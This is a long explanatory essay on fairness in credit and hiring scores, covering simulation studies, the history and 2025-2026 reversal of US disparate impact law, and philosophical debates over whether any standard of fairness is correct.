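A gap can appear to shrink because some people have stopped applying. Suppose 100 reliable people in Group B apply for loans, and the lender approves 50. Of the 50 it refuses, 40 do not apply again. If the lender approves the same 50 people next year, its approval rate among reliable applicants rises from 50% to 83%, although it has not treated anyone better. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* found this kind of survivorship bias in a simulated lending market, both with and without fairness rules. The equal outcome and equal opportunity rules reduced the immediate difference between groups in how many people stayed, but did not guarantee fairness in the long run.

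In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), Palit, Das and colleagues built a lending simulator in which people apply less often if lenders keep refusing their group. They compared equal opportunity with equality of outcome, which they define as equal average wealth, not equal approval rates. Under equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Under equality of outcome, almost everyone received a loan. A lender that penalised differences in wealth closed the wealth gap and kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

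This is a strong result for the simulator, but it depends on the generous assumption that borrowers can never lose by borrowing, since repaying makes them richer and defaulting leaves their wealth unchanged. Liu and colleagues found harm because they assumed that defaults did damage. If real defaults lead to fees, lost property or higher interest rates, lending to almost everyone could be much worse than Palit and colleagues suggest.

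Refused applicants are also missing from a lender's repayment records. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender can find no unfairness among the people it accepted while treating the whole population unfairly. This is clearest for equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. If the lender checks only the people it accepted, that rate is 100% in every group and the gap is zero, however many reliable applicants it refused.

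The lender could use a formula to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, but the errors may differ between groups. Suppose it refuses 50% of Group B and overestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 10 percentage points, while it refuses 20% of Group A and overestimates theirs by 5. Its estimate of the share who would repay is then 5 points too high for Group B as a whole and 1 point too high for Group A. If the two groups' estimates were equal, Group A's real repayment rate would be 4 points higher than Group B's.

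Valdrighi and colleagues show how to limit this problem. A lender can guarantee a true gap of no more than four points on this measure by keeping the apparent gap and the difference caused by its guesses each within two points. Their method also encourages the lender to accept a wider range of people, so that it learns more about groups it usually refuses. In simulations, the method was nearly as fair as a lender that knew everyone's outcome. The lender loses money to get this additional information, since some of the loans will fail.

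Policing can produce misleading records in a similar way. In work by Danielle Ensign and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, police send more patrols to neighbourhoods with more recorded crime, find more crime there, and so have a reason to send even more. *FairSense* (2025) simulated predictive policing and found that long-term fairness depended strongly on how much crime police discovered outside the supposed hot spots.

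### What simulations cannot show

*FairSense* calls its simulations "what-if" analysis, and the term fits most of this research. A simulation can show that a policy would cause harm if loans affected people in a certain way, but not that loans do affect them that way. Liu and colleagues had data on how often people with each score repaid, but they chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points themselves.

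Those choices can reverse the result. In the example with 100 people, approving 70% of the group lowers its average score by 6 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, a loan would help anyone with a repayment chance above 50%, and approving the same people, with the same chances of repaying, would raise the group's average by 13.5 points.

Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* uses the same collection of credit scores as Liu and colleagues. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* uses the same kind of credit data, as do Jabbari and Wang. The 2003 collection shows who fell behind on debts in the following 18 to 24 months, but not what would have happened to the same people under a different lending policy.

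Palit and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. Ordinary credit data come from a single approval rule and do not follow people through repeated decisions. A real experiment might require a lender to use a policy it expected to harm a protected group, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. Few people have studied the long-term fairness of clinical scores. *FairSense* simulated opioid risk scores and reported no known earlier work on their long-term fairness.

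Some evidence comes from real decisions. Amsterdam's pilot showed that a correction tested on old files could fail with new applicants. Evaluations of the kidney waiting list showed that the relative gain from another correction could last more than two years. Neither case shows whether a decision changed people's later scores. Liu and colleagues point to older research on affirmative action in medical schools and companies, but those programmes did not use the formulas in their model.

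Lenders could learn more without deliberately harming anyone. People who score just above a threshold are very similar to those who score just below it, but the lender approves only those above. By following both for several years, researchers could estimate how a loan affects later scores, and whether the effect differs between groups. A lender could use these estimates to predict what would happen if it lowered the threshold slightly. They would be much less useful for predicting what would happen to people far below the threshold, whom a rule of equal outcome may also require the lender to approve.

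## How United States law changed its standard

A lender that tracks its borrowers for years can still have an outdated score, because the law may change what the lender has to avoid. Starting in 1971, American courts and agencies held institutions responsible for unequal results as well as unequal treatment. Federal agencies have been abandoning that position since 2025, but Congress has not repealed the statutes behind it, and many states still apply the older standard.

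### From Griggs to the effects test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than White ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate.

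In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that criticises this reading, notes that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

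*Griggs* interpreted a statute, not the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution simply because it affects one race more than another. Disparate impact claims therefore depend on what Congress has enacted.

Lending followed in 1977, when federal regulators wrote an "effects test" into Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces the text, in which the regulators cited *Griggs* and wrote that Congress had intended the same approach for credit. A lender could defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no practice with less unequal results could reasonably meet that need equally well.

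### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If the ratio is below 80%, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact.

The carpenters' test fails by a wide margin, while Gottfredson's simulated adjustment would pass:

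| | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 76% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Adjusted scores | 76% | 69% | 0.91 |

With the original White pass rate, at least 28 of the 45 Black carpenters would have to pass to satisfy the rule, instead of 13. The rule is a loose version of equal outcome, and the gap it tolerates depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 95% and 80% satisfy the rule (a ratio of 0.84), although the second group is four times as likely to be rejected. Rates of 8% and 5% fail it (a ratio of 0.63), although they are only three percentage points apart. Small samples also make the ratio unstable, so the Guidelines allow agencies to consider sample size and statistical significance.

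An employer that fails the rule may still be within the law, because the Guidelines let it defend the test by validating it, for instance by showing that scores predict job performance, as the carpenter study tried to do. Validation can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for that kind of study.

The Supreme Court made claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery with mostly non-White cannery workers and mostly White staff elsewhere. It held that workers could not rely on those percentages alone and had to identify the practice that caused the difference. It also left them with the burden of proving that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

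1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The same Act also banned adjusting test scores by race. An employer may therefore have to replace a test that has unequal results, but it cannot equalise them by giving one group extra points.

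### Ricci and the two kinds of liability

New Haven, Connecticut, faced this problem when it gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 64% of White candidates passed the captain's exam, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of White and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city could face a disparate impact claim from the candidates who did badly if it kept the results, or a disparate treatment claim from those who did well if it discarded them.

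The city discarded the results. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Court ruled for them five to four. It held that an employer can take such a race-based step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the exams were related to the job and the city had no strong evidence of an equally good alternative that it had refused to use.

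Under the ruling, the timing of a correction matters. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Candidates who have already taken a test have a stronger claim to its results. This distinction is clear for an exam given once, but less clear for a formula that an employer refits every month using earlier applicants' results.

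The Court did not decide whether the Constitution permits disparate impact liability. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to, because the law pushed employers to make decisions based on race.

### The federal reversal

Changes since 2025 have affected three levels of law. Only Congress can amend a statute. An agency can issue regulations and guidelines under a statute, but courts can reject its interpretation. An agency also sets an enforcement policy, which determines the cases it brings but usually doesn't stop other people from suing.

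| Level | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title VII has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991 | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, without mentioning effects |
| Regulation or guidelines | The 1978 Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to withdraw | An effects test from 1977, which the CFPB removed in July 2026 |
| Federal enforcement policy | Agencies must give disparate impact cases low priority | The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission have stopped pursuing disparate impact |

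President Trump started the reversal on April 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14281. The order set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. It did not amend Title VII or any other statute.

The CFPB then removed the effects test from Regulation B. It proposed the change in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. Law firm Husch Blackwell's note *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the proposal. Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected trait. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike down the rule.

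In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its Guidelines were unconstitutional. The office would let an employer defend a practice as a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job. As Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, the opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court.

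The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit law, changed its enforcement policy on August 7. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* says that the agency will stop pursuing disparate impact claims of any kind, and that the statement does not override state law. According to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*, the agency also changed three companies' obligations under earlier settlements.

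On July 6, 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It next sent its plan to withdraw the 1978 Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review says the government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027.

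Withdrawing the Guidelines would have limited legal effect. The EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the Guidelines have always been advice on interpreting the statute. The other agencies that adopted them could continue to use them. But employers would lose an agreed method of showing that a test is valid, and could still face lawsuits in which they might have to show it.

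### Two standards on the same day

Many states responded by reaffirming the older standard. In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and that state and federal law still forbid unjustified disparate impacts. The same month, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislators had passed a bill to let the state do more to enforce discrimination law in lending and housing. Maryland had added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May.

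Suppose that in August 2026 a New York lender uses one formula for car loans and mortgages. It approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The formula uses the length of time people have lived at their current address. The lender finds that a version without this variable predicts repayment equally well and approves 58% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86.

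For the car loans, the CFPB's rule allows the lender to keep the variable unless it chose the variable as a proxy for race. Keeping it is still risky in New York, where the financial regulator has warned lenders that a disparate impact may violate state law. For the mortgages, the lender also has to consider the federal Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. The housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on disparate impact, but the repeal would not overturn that decision. Someone who applies for both loans could therefore come under a different federal standard for each.

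Dropping the variable could still expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment, even though it would apply the same rule to everyone. The CFPB's new commentary covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies with the intention of "advantaging" people because of a protected trait. If the lender's records show that it changed the formula to approve more Black applicants, a rejected White applicant might use them as evidence. The lender would have a better defence if it could show that it was looking for unnecessary barriers to any group and that the new formula was at least as accurate as the old one.

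### The case against disparate impact

The best argument against disparate impact liability is that it may pressure employers to treat individuals differently by race, which the government could not lawfully do itself. Nearly every requirement affects some group more than another, and an employer cannot be sure that a court will accept its justification. Equalizing results across groups may be cheaper and safer than defending the requirement.

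*Ricci* supports this argument. New Haven had a good defence for its exams, but it discarded them partly because it feared a lawsuit. The Employment Service's experience also supports the argument, because the agency expected employers to balance their workforces by race whether or not they used its test. The FTC adds that agencies can choose which of countless disparities to pursue, and that a discrimination claim may stigmatise a company even if nobody there intended to discriminate.

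But these problems might justify only a clearer defence for employers, not one as broad as the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. The Office's list of presumably job-related requirements includes high-school graduation and aptitude tests, the two kinds that Duke Power used. The Office replies that segregation at Duke Power made deliberate discrimination likely, so *Griggs* is consistent with a law aimed at hidden intent. This is a plausible account of the company's motives but a strained reading of the decision. The Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and said that the lack of intent did not save the requirements.

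### The case for disparate impact

The best argument on the other side is that a pointless barrier harms qualified people whatever the reason for it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the legal test is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She writes that this test matters more with automated tools because they can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

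The FTC answers that judges have long experience exposing false excuses for deliberate discrimination. That experience helps when a manager is hiding a motive, but much less when software fitted to old records gives weight to a ZIP code or an employment gap and nobody at the company intended it to exclude anyone. An intent standard would find no violation in such a case, even if the variable had little or nothing to do with the job.

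The two sides disagree about whether anyone has been wronged in that case. A supporter of the intent standard can regret a useless requirement but see it as a business mistake that competitors will exploit. A supporter of disparate impact thinks the rejected applicants are entitled to a reason.

A narrower dispute concerns what the credit statute means. The CFPB and the FTC rely on its wording, which does not refer to effects. The National Consumer Law Center replies that a Senate report on the statute endorsed the approach in *Griggs*, and that Congress amended the statute several times over fifty years without rejecting the effects test. Courts will have to decide, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

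### A score built to the earlier rule

A lender whose score was designed to pass the effects test does not have to rebuild it just because the CFPB changed the rule. Whether it should depends on how it corrected the score. If it replaced one variable with another that predicts repayment equally well, the change still offers some protection under state law. If it accepted a less accurate formula only to improve its approval ratio, the formula may now be a legal risk. Separate thresholds for racial groups were already disparate treatment under the earlier rule.

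Going back to the old formula also has risks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but that protection does not cover claims under state law or the Fair Housing Act. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* similarly advises employers to keep documenting why their tests are necessary. Records of accuracy are useful under either standard, but records of trying to reach a particular racial balance may help under one and hurt under the other.

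### Data about race and the European approach

Lenders also need to know applicants' race to measure disparate impact, but American law generally forbids them to ask, except in mortgage lending. Analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The FTC criticises this method for its high error rates among minorities, which it sees as another reason to distrust disparate impact claims. The errors can hide a disparity, as they did when the company behind VantageScore checked its own score.

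The European Union deals with this problem more directly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

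The permission to examine ethnicity makes a correction easier to test, but it does not specify which standard of fairness the provider should apply or allow a bank to set a separate threshold for each ethnic group. The American changes also go in the opposite direction on data. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency dropped the collection of prices and reasons for refusal from its rule on small-business lending in May 2026, which will make unequal treatment in that market harder to detect.

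### What a change in law can show about fairness

The CFPB defended its new rule mainly by arguing about what the statute means. People could accept that argument and still want Congress to add an effects test, or they could believe that Congress intended one in the 1970s and think the test was a mistake.

The CFPB considered the rule's consequences but did not measure them. It expected lower compliance costs but had no data to quantify them, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. The agency thought some consumers might get lower prices or faster decisions, while others might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. Whether that exchange is fair depends on how large each effect is and who bears it, but the rule includes no estimate of either.

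Fifty years of agreement among regulators on the effects test is good evidence of how they understood the law, but weaker evidence that the test is fair, because each regulator may have been following the last. If legality determined fairness, the New York lender's formula could be fair for a car loan in a state with no disparate impact law and unfair for the same loan in New York, even if the applicants, prices and chances of repayment were identical.

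## Whether changing standards leave any standard correct

If crossing a state line cannot turn the New York lender's formula from unfair to fair, something other than the law must decide which it is. A sceptic can answer that nothing does. American regulators accepted the effects test for almost fifty years and then dropped it, and the Employment Service adjusted test scores for a decade before Congress banned the practice. The sceptic takes changes like these as evidence that people have standards of fairness but that no standard is correct. The argument has four steps:

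1. The standards of fairness that people accept differ between times and places.
2. If accepted standards differ in this way, no standard is correct independently of time and place.
3. So no standard of fairness is correct independently of time and place.
4. So a correction to a score only expresses the values of the people who made it.

*James Rachels*, a University of Maryland outline of an essay by that philosopher, gives a general version of the argument, about moral codes, both with and without the linking premise in step 2. The conclusion does not follow without that premise.

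Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3. When the Employment Service ranked applicants with tables based on people who already had jobs, it made a mistake by its own standard, whatever the truth about fairness. People who make a correction can also violate a standard they share with the rest of society. Step 3 would therefore show, at most, that the choice of standard depends on somebody's values.

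### Whether the standards really differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines descriptive moral relativism as the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread, and much more significant than their agreements. Societies can differ in their practices without having this kind of disagreement.

Two banks both want a score that predicts repayment equally well for everyone. One adds 20 points to recent graduates' scores because it believes the formula underestimates them, while the other adds nothing because it believes the formula is accurate. The banks disagree about a fact, and tracking repayment by enough graduates for a few years would settle it.

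A college adds points for applicants whose schools taught no advanced mathematics, because it thinks nobody should lose a place over a class their school never offered. Ten years later every school teaches the subject, so the college drops the points. Its rule has changed, but it is applying the same principle to new circumstances.

Two managers agree on all the data about a hiring test, including that a lower passing mark for one group would let in five more good workers and five more poor ones. One manager thinks the good workers' chances matter most, while the other thinks everyone should face the same mark. They disagree about values, and more data might not bring them closer to agreement.

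Only the managers' disagreement, which is about values, gives the sceptic much support. Many reversals in the history of bias correction were at least partly about evidence or changed circumstances. Doctors gave up the kidney multiplier largely because the evidence for it was weak. The CFPB defended its limits on special credit programmes partly by claiming that credit markets had changed. The European ruling on insurance is closer to a disagreement about values, because it would stand even if the insurers' statistics were perfect.

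The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism* (1998) gives the relativist's reply that such explanations do not cover some disputes, such as whether to sacrifice one innocent person to save a hundred. It also reports a reply from Michael Walzer, who expected standards to vary with the good at stake, that societies share a rule against killing the innocent only in a very general form, since they disagree about who is innocent. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that a lender should treat similar applicants alike, but people disagree about which applicants are similar.

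### What surveys of the public find

People disagree about fair scoring even within one country. The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,594 American adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018). Black respondents were more likely than White respondents (45% to 25%) to consider a personal finance score based on many kinds of consumer data fair. But they were also more likely (61% to 49%) to consider a score used in parole decisions unfair.

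Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for granting bail. Each model equalised one property between racial groups and left another unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates over equal accuracy, but a sizeable minority strongly preferred the opposite, and the same was true of every other trade-off in the experiment.

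People's judgments of fairness also depend on how researchers describe a case. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked people how to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. People most often chose to divide it in proportion to those rates. When the researchers revealed the applicants' races, support for giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate was higher if that person was Black.

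*Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) compared how Americans and Norwegians divided pay between pairs of workers in identical situations. The Americans accepted more inequality. The researchers attributed this to different views of fairness, since both groups cared about efficiency to about the same degree.

Some of this disagreement may still be about facts. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about the information that a formula for predicting reoffending might use. Participants rated each item on eight properties, such as reliability and relevance. The researchers could predict from these ratings, with more than 85% accuracy, whether a person would call the item fair. Two people who disagree about using a defendant's family history may therefore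 share a principle but differ over whether family history predicts crime.

Surveys cannot establish which standard is correct. Suppose 60% of people in one town prefer equal error rates and 60% in the next prefer calibration. If majorities determined the answer, a calibrated score with unequal error rates would be unfair in the first town and fair in the second, and a campaign that changed enough minds could make the same score fair in both. Majorities have also accepted segregation. Surveys are more useful for finding considerations that experts have overlooked and for predicting whether the public will tolerate a correction.

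### From what people accept to what is true

The objection to surveys also applies to step 2. Oxford University Press explains in a summary of Rachels's essay that the argument draws a conclusion about what is the case from a premise about what people believe. Past societies disagreed about the origin of the Earth, but nobody concludes from this that it had no particular origin.

A sceptic can answer that morality is different, because astronomers have ways of settling their disputes. This makes step 2 more plausible, but it also changes the premise. The premise is now that some disagreements about fairness would remain even if everyone knew all the facts and reasoned well, and that the best explanation is that there is no independent truth. The sceptic has to show both claims, and a list of different customs cannot do that. The main positions in the philosophical debate differ mostly over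 whether anyone can.

### Relativism

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, defends the view that two people can be subject to different moral demands without any deeper demand on both of them that explains the difference. He derives it from two assumptions:

- A moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect such as confusion.
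- Some people reject demands that others are subject to, and do so without any such failing.

The first assumption rests on Harman's view that a moral demand always gives a person a compelling reason to act, whereas a law can apply to people who have no reason to obey it. He thinks the person must be able to reach that reason by sound reasoning from what they already want, intend and believe. For the second assumption, he gives the example of professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain and who may be neither misinformed nor irrational.

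This argument is much better than the sceptic's because it explains why disagreement would matter to truth. But it also implies that the demand to stop would not apply to a lender who saw nothing wrong with refusing every Black applicant and had made no mistake of fact or logic. Many people will not accept this implication, and many philosophers reject the first assumption because of it. They hold that a demand can apply to people whom it does not motivate.

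Harman calls it a misuse of language to judge an agent by a morality that the agent does not accept. Someone today who thinks score adjustments are wrong could therefore say that officials acted wrongly in 1981 only if those officials accepted a principle that ruled the adjustments out. They may have accepted such a principle. Any who believed in the Civil Rights Act's language against preferential treatment were open to criticism by their own morality.

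David Wong's version of relativism sets more limits. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong sees morality as serving two functions, social cooperation and individual flourishing. Human nature restricts which moralities can do this. People are partly self-interested, for example, so every adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good. But these limits still allow several moralities that rank the same values differently. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) calls the result a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, and supports this view by comparing traditions centred on community with those centred on individual rights.

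On this account, a past correction would be wrong in any society if it made cooperation impossible, or if it took from one group and gave that group nothing in return. Any other correction should be judged by the priorities of the society that adopted it. Present-day critics who rank those priorities differently could prefer another correction, but that would not make the old one wrong.

It is hard to decide which society's priorities count. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Confucian families living in the individualistic United States, who belong to two groups with conflicting values. A national credit score raises the same problem on a larger scale, since it covers people from different states, religions and political movements. If the majority's values decide the standard, dissenters are mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. If the standard depends on each person's mix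 of groups, there may be almost as many true standards as borrowers. The review also notes that a universalist can explain much of this variety with one general principle that requires different things in different circumstances, as the college's principle did.

### Realism and moral progress

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the history of changing standards supports this view. Over centuries, societies have moved towards what he calls liberal values: the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. Every country has outlawed slavery. Torture and colonial conquest are no longer respectable, and Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

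Huemer thinks the other explanations fail. Genes cannot change fast enough to explain why Americans turned against segregation within decades. Separate economic or political causes might explain the end of slavery in one country or votes for women in another, but then it would be a coincidence that so many changes fit one ethical outlook. He compares the pattern to science, where early societies held very different beliefs and later ones converged as they discovered the truth.

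Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that there is less of a coincidence than this suggests, because the changes influenced one another. People who accept an argument for equality in one case may extend it to others to be consistent. Societies also learn from past disasters, adopt similar technologies and economies, and need shared norms to cooperate globally. None of these explanations requires moral truths that exist independently of human minds. Hopster accepts that there has been a general trend but thinks selective evidence and a Western perspective make it look more robust than it is.

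*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that calling the trend progress requires both a moral standard and evidence that the changes meet it. Evidence that equality has spread will not convince someone who doubts that equality is the right standard.

Even if Huemer is right, his argument does little to help us choose between standards for a score. People who want one threshold for everyone and people who want equal results both say they believe people are morally equal. Their disputes haven't moved steadily in one direction either, as the federal retreat from disparate impact shows.

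A realist can judge a past correction by present standards if those standards are better supported and not just more recent. Huemer says that we may still lack a great deal of moral knowledge. If race-norming was unfair, it was already unfair in 1981, when few people knew about it. Whether its designers deserve blame is a separate question, since they may have done their best with the evidence and arguments they had.

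Realism also does not require the same rule everywhere. A true principle could require a college to add points while some schools teach no advanced mathematics and to stop once they all do. The two decisions would differ because the circumstances did, but both would be correct whatever people believed at the time.

### One concept and several conceptions

The sceptic assumes that people with different standards are disagreeing about the same thing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls explained how they could be by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People share the concept if they agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people when assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They hold different conceptions if they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is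 proper.

The distinction shows that defenders of calibration and defenders of error-rate balance disagree about the same idea, that a score should not treat people differently without good reason. Each side proposes a way to make that idea specific. The officials who introduced race-norming in 1981 and the members of Congress who banned it in 1991 can also be seen as answering the same question differently, so one answer may be worse than the other.

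The distinction's weakness is that the shared concept settles very little. Both sides in the dispute over race-norming could accept it, because their whole argument was about whether using race was arbitrary. Rawls needed a further argument to reach his own principles. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He meant those principles for a society's main institutions taken together, so they do not directly determine where a lender should set a threshold. Anyone who judges an old correction by present standards must therefore argue for a particular conception, and the date when people came to accept that conception does not support the argument.

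### Essentially contested concepts

Rawls hoped that argument would favour one conception. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought that for some concepts it never would, but that disputes about them could still be rational.

He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores or official judges, where the champion is whichever team plays best. One team perfects speed and another direction, and each has supporters who sincerely call it the true champion. The supporters know that others use the title differently, and they keep trying to convert one another.

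Gallie set out seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All sides recognise the authority of an original example.
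7. It is plausible that their competition keeps up or improves the original achievement.

Gallie's last two conditions answer the objection that the supporters may simply be confused, because "best at speed" and "best at direction" are different things and nobody needs to fight over the word "champions". He replied that the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating one admired model.

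He applied the idea to social justice, which he thought people commonly described in two main ways. One is that justice gives people what they merit. The other is that people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them so that everyone who cooperates can have one. An employer who hires strictly by predicted performance is close to the merit description, while the cooperative description gives more support to lowering a hiring barrier for people whom the economy has left behind.

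Fairness in American employment tests meets most of Gallie's conditions. Both sides claim the same original example, the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Opponents of race-conscious adjustments cite its ban on treating people differently by race, while supporters of disparate impact cite its aim of opening jobs that had been closed to Black workers. It is less clear that competition between the two sides has improved anything, as the seventh condition requires. The long dispute produced better studies of what tests measure, but it also left employers unsure which tests they could safely use. Gallie admitted that the seventh condition might fail in some cases, and that competition could do more harm than good.

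The objection about confusion is also harder to answer for scores than for skittles. Calibration and error-rate balance have exact definitions, so people could drop the word "fair" and report which of them a score meets. This would clear up some disputes, and it would have helped in the argument over COMPAS. But a court would still have to decide whether to use the score, and people would still argue about which property should count in its favour.

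Gallie did not conclude that every use of a contested concept is as good as any other. Suppose an official who tentatively favours a single threshold learns that it rejects half of the good workers in one group, and changes sides. Committed supporters of the single threshold are not persuaded, but they can see that the figure counts against their view and that the official's change was reasonable. Criticism of a past correction can likewise have force without persuading everyone. The older standard also remains worth studying, because Gallie thought that people who recognise a concept as contested should treat rival uses as a permanent source of criticism of their own use.

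### Choosing under moral uncertainty

An employer with jobs to fill cannot wait for philosophers to agree. It can, however, treat doubt about fairness somewhat like doubt about facts. Suppose its managers have a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 that equal treatment is the correct standard. They have a credence of 0.4 that good workers should instead have an equal chance of passing, whatever their group. They can use raw scores or adjusted ones, and they give each policy a moral cost under each standard:

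| Policy | Cost if equal treatment is correct | Cost if equal chances are correct | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Adjusted scores | 4 | 0 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 |

The adjusted scores have the lower expected loss, although the managers think equal treatment is more likely to be correct. Given these figures, they should switch to raw scores only if they become more than 10/14, or about 71%, confident that equal treatment is correct.

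The calculation relies on a comparison that may be impossible. A believer in equal treatment can say that one breach is twice as bad as another, and a believer in equal chances can say the same about wrongly rejected workers. But neither view provides a way to compare the two kinds of wrong. If the managers tripled every figure in the equal treatment column, the policies would keep their order and proportions, so nothing that a believer in equal treatment cares about would change. Yet the expected loss from adjusted scores would rise to 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, and raw scores would then have the lower expected loss.

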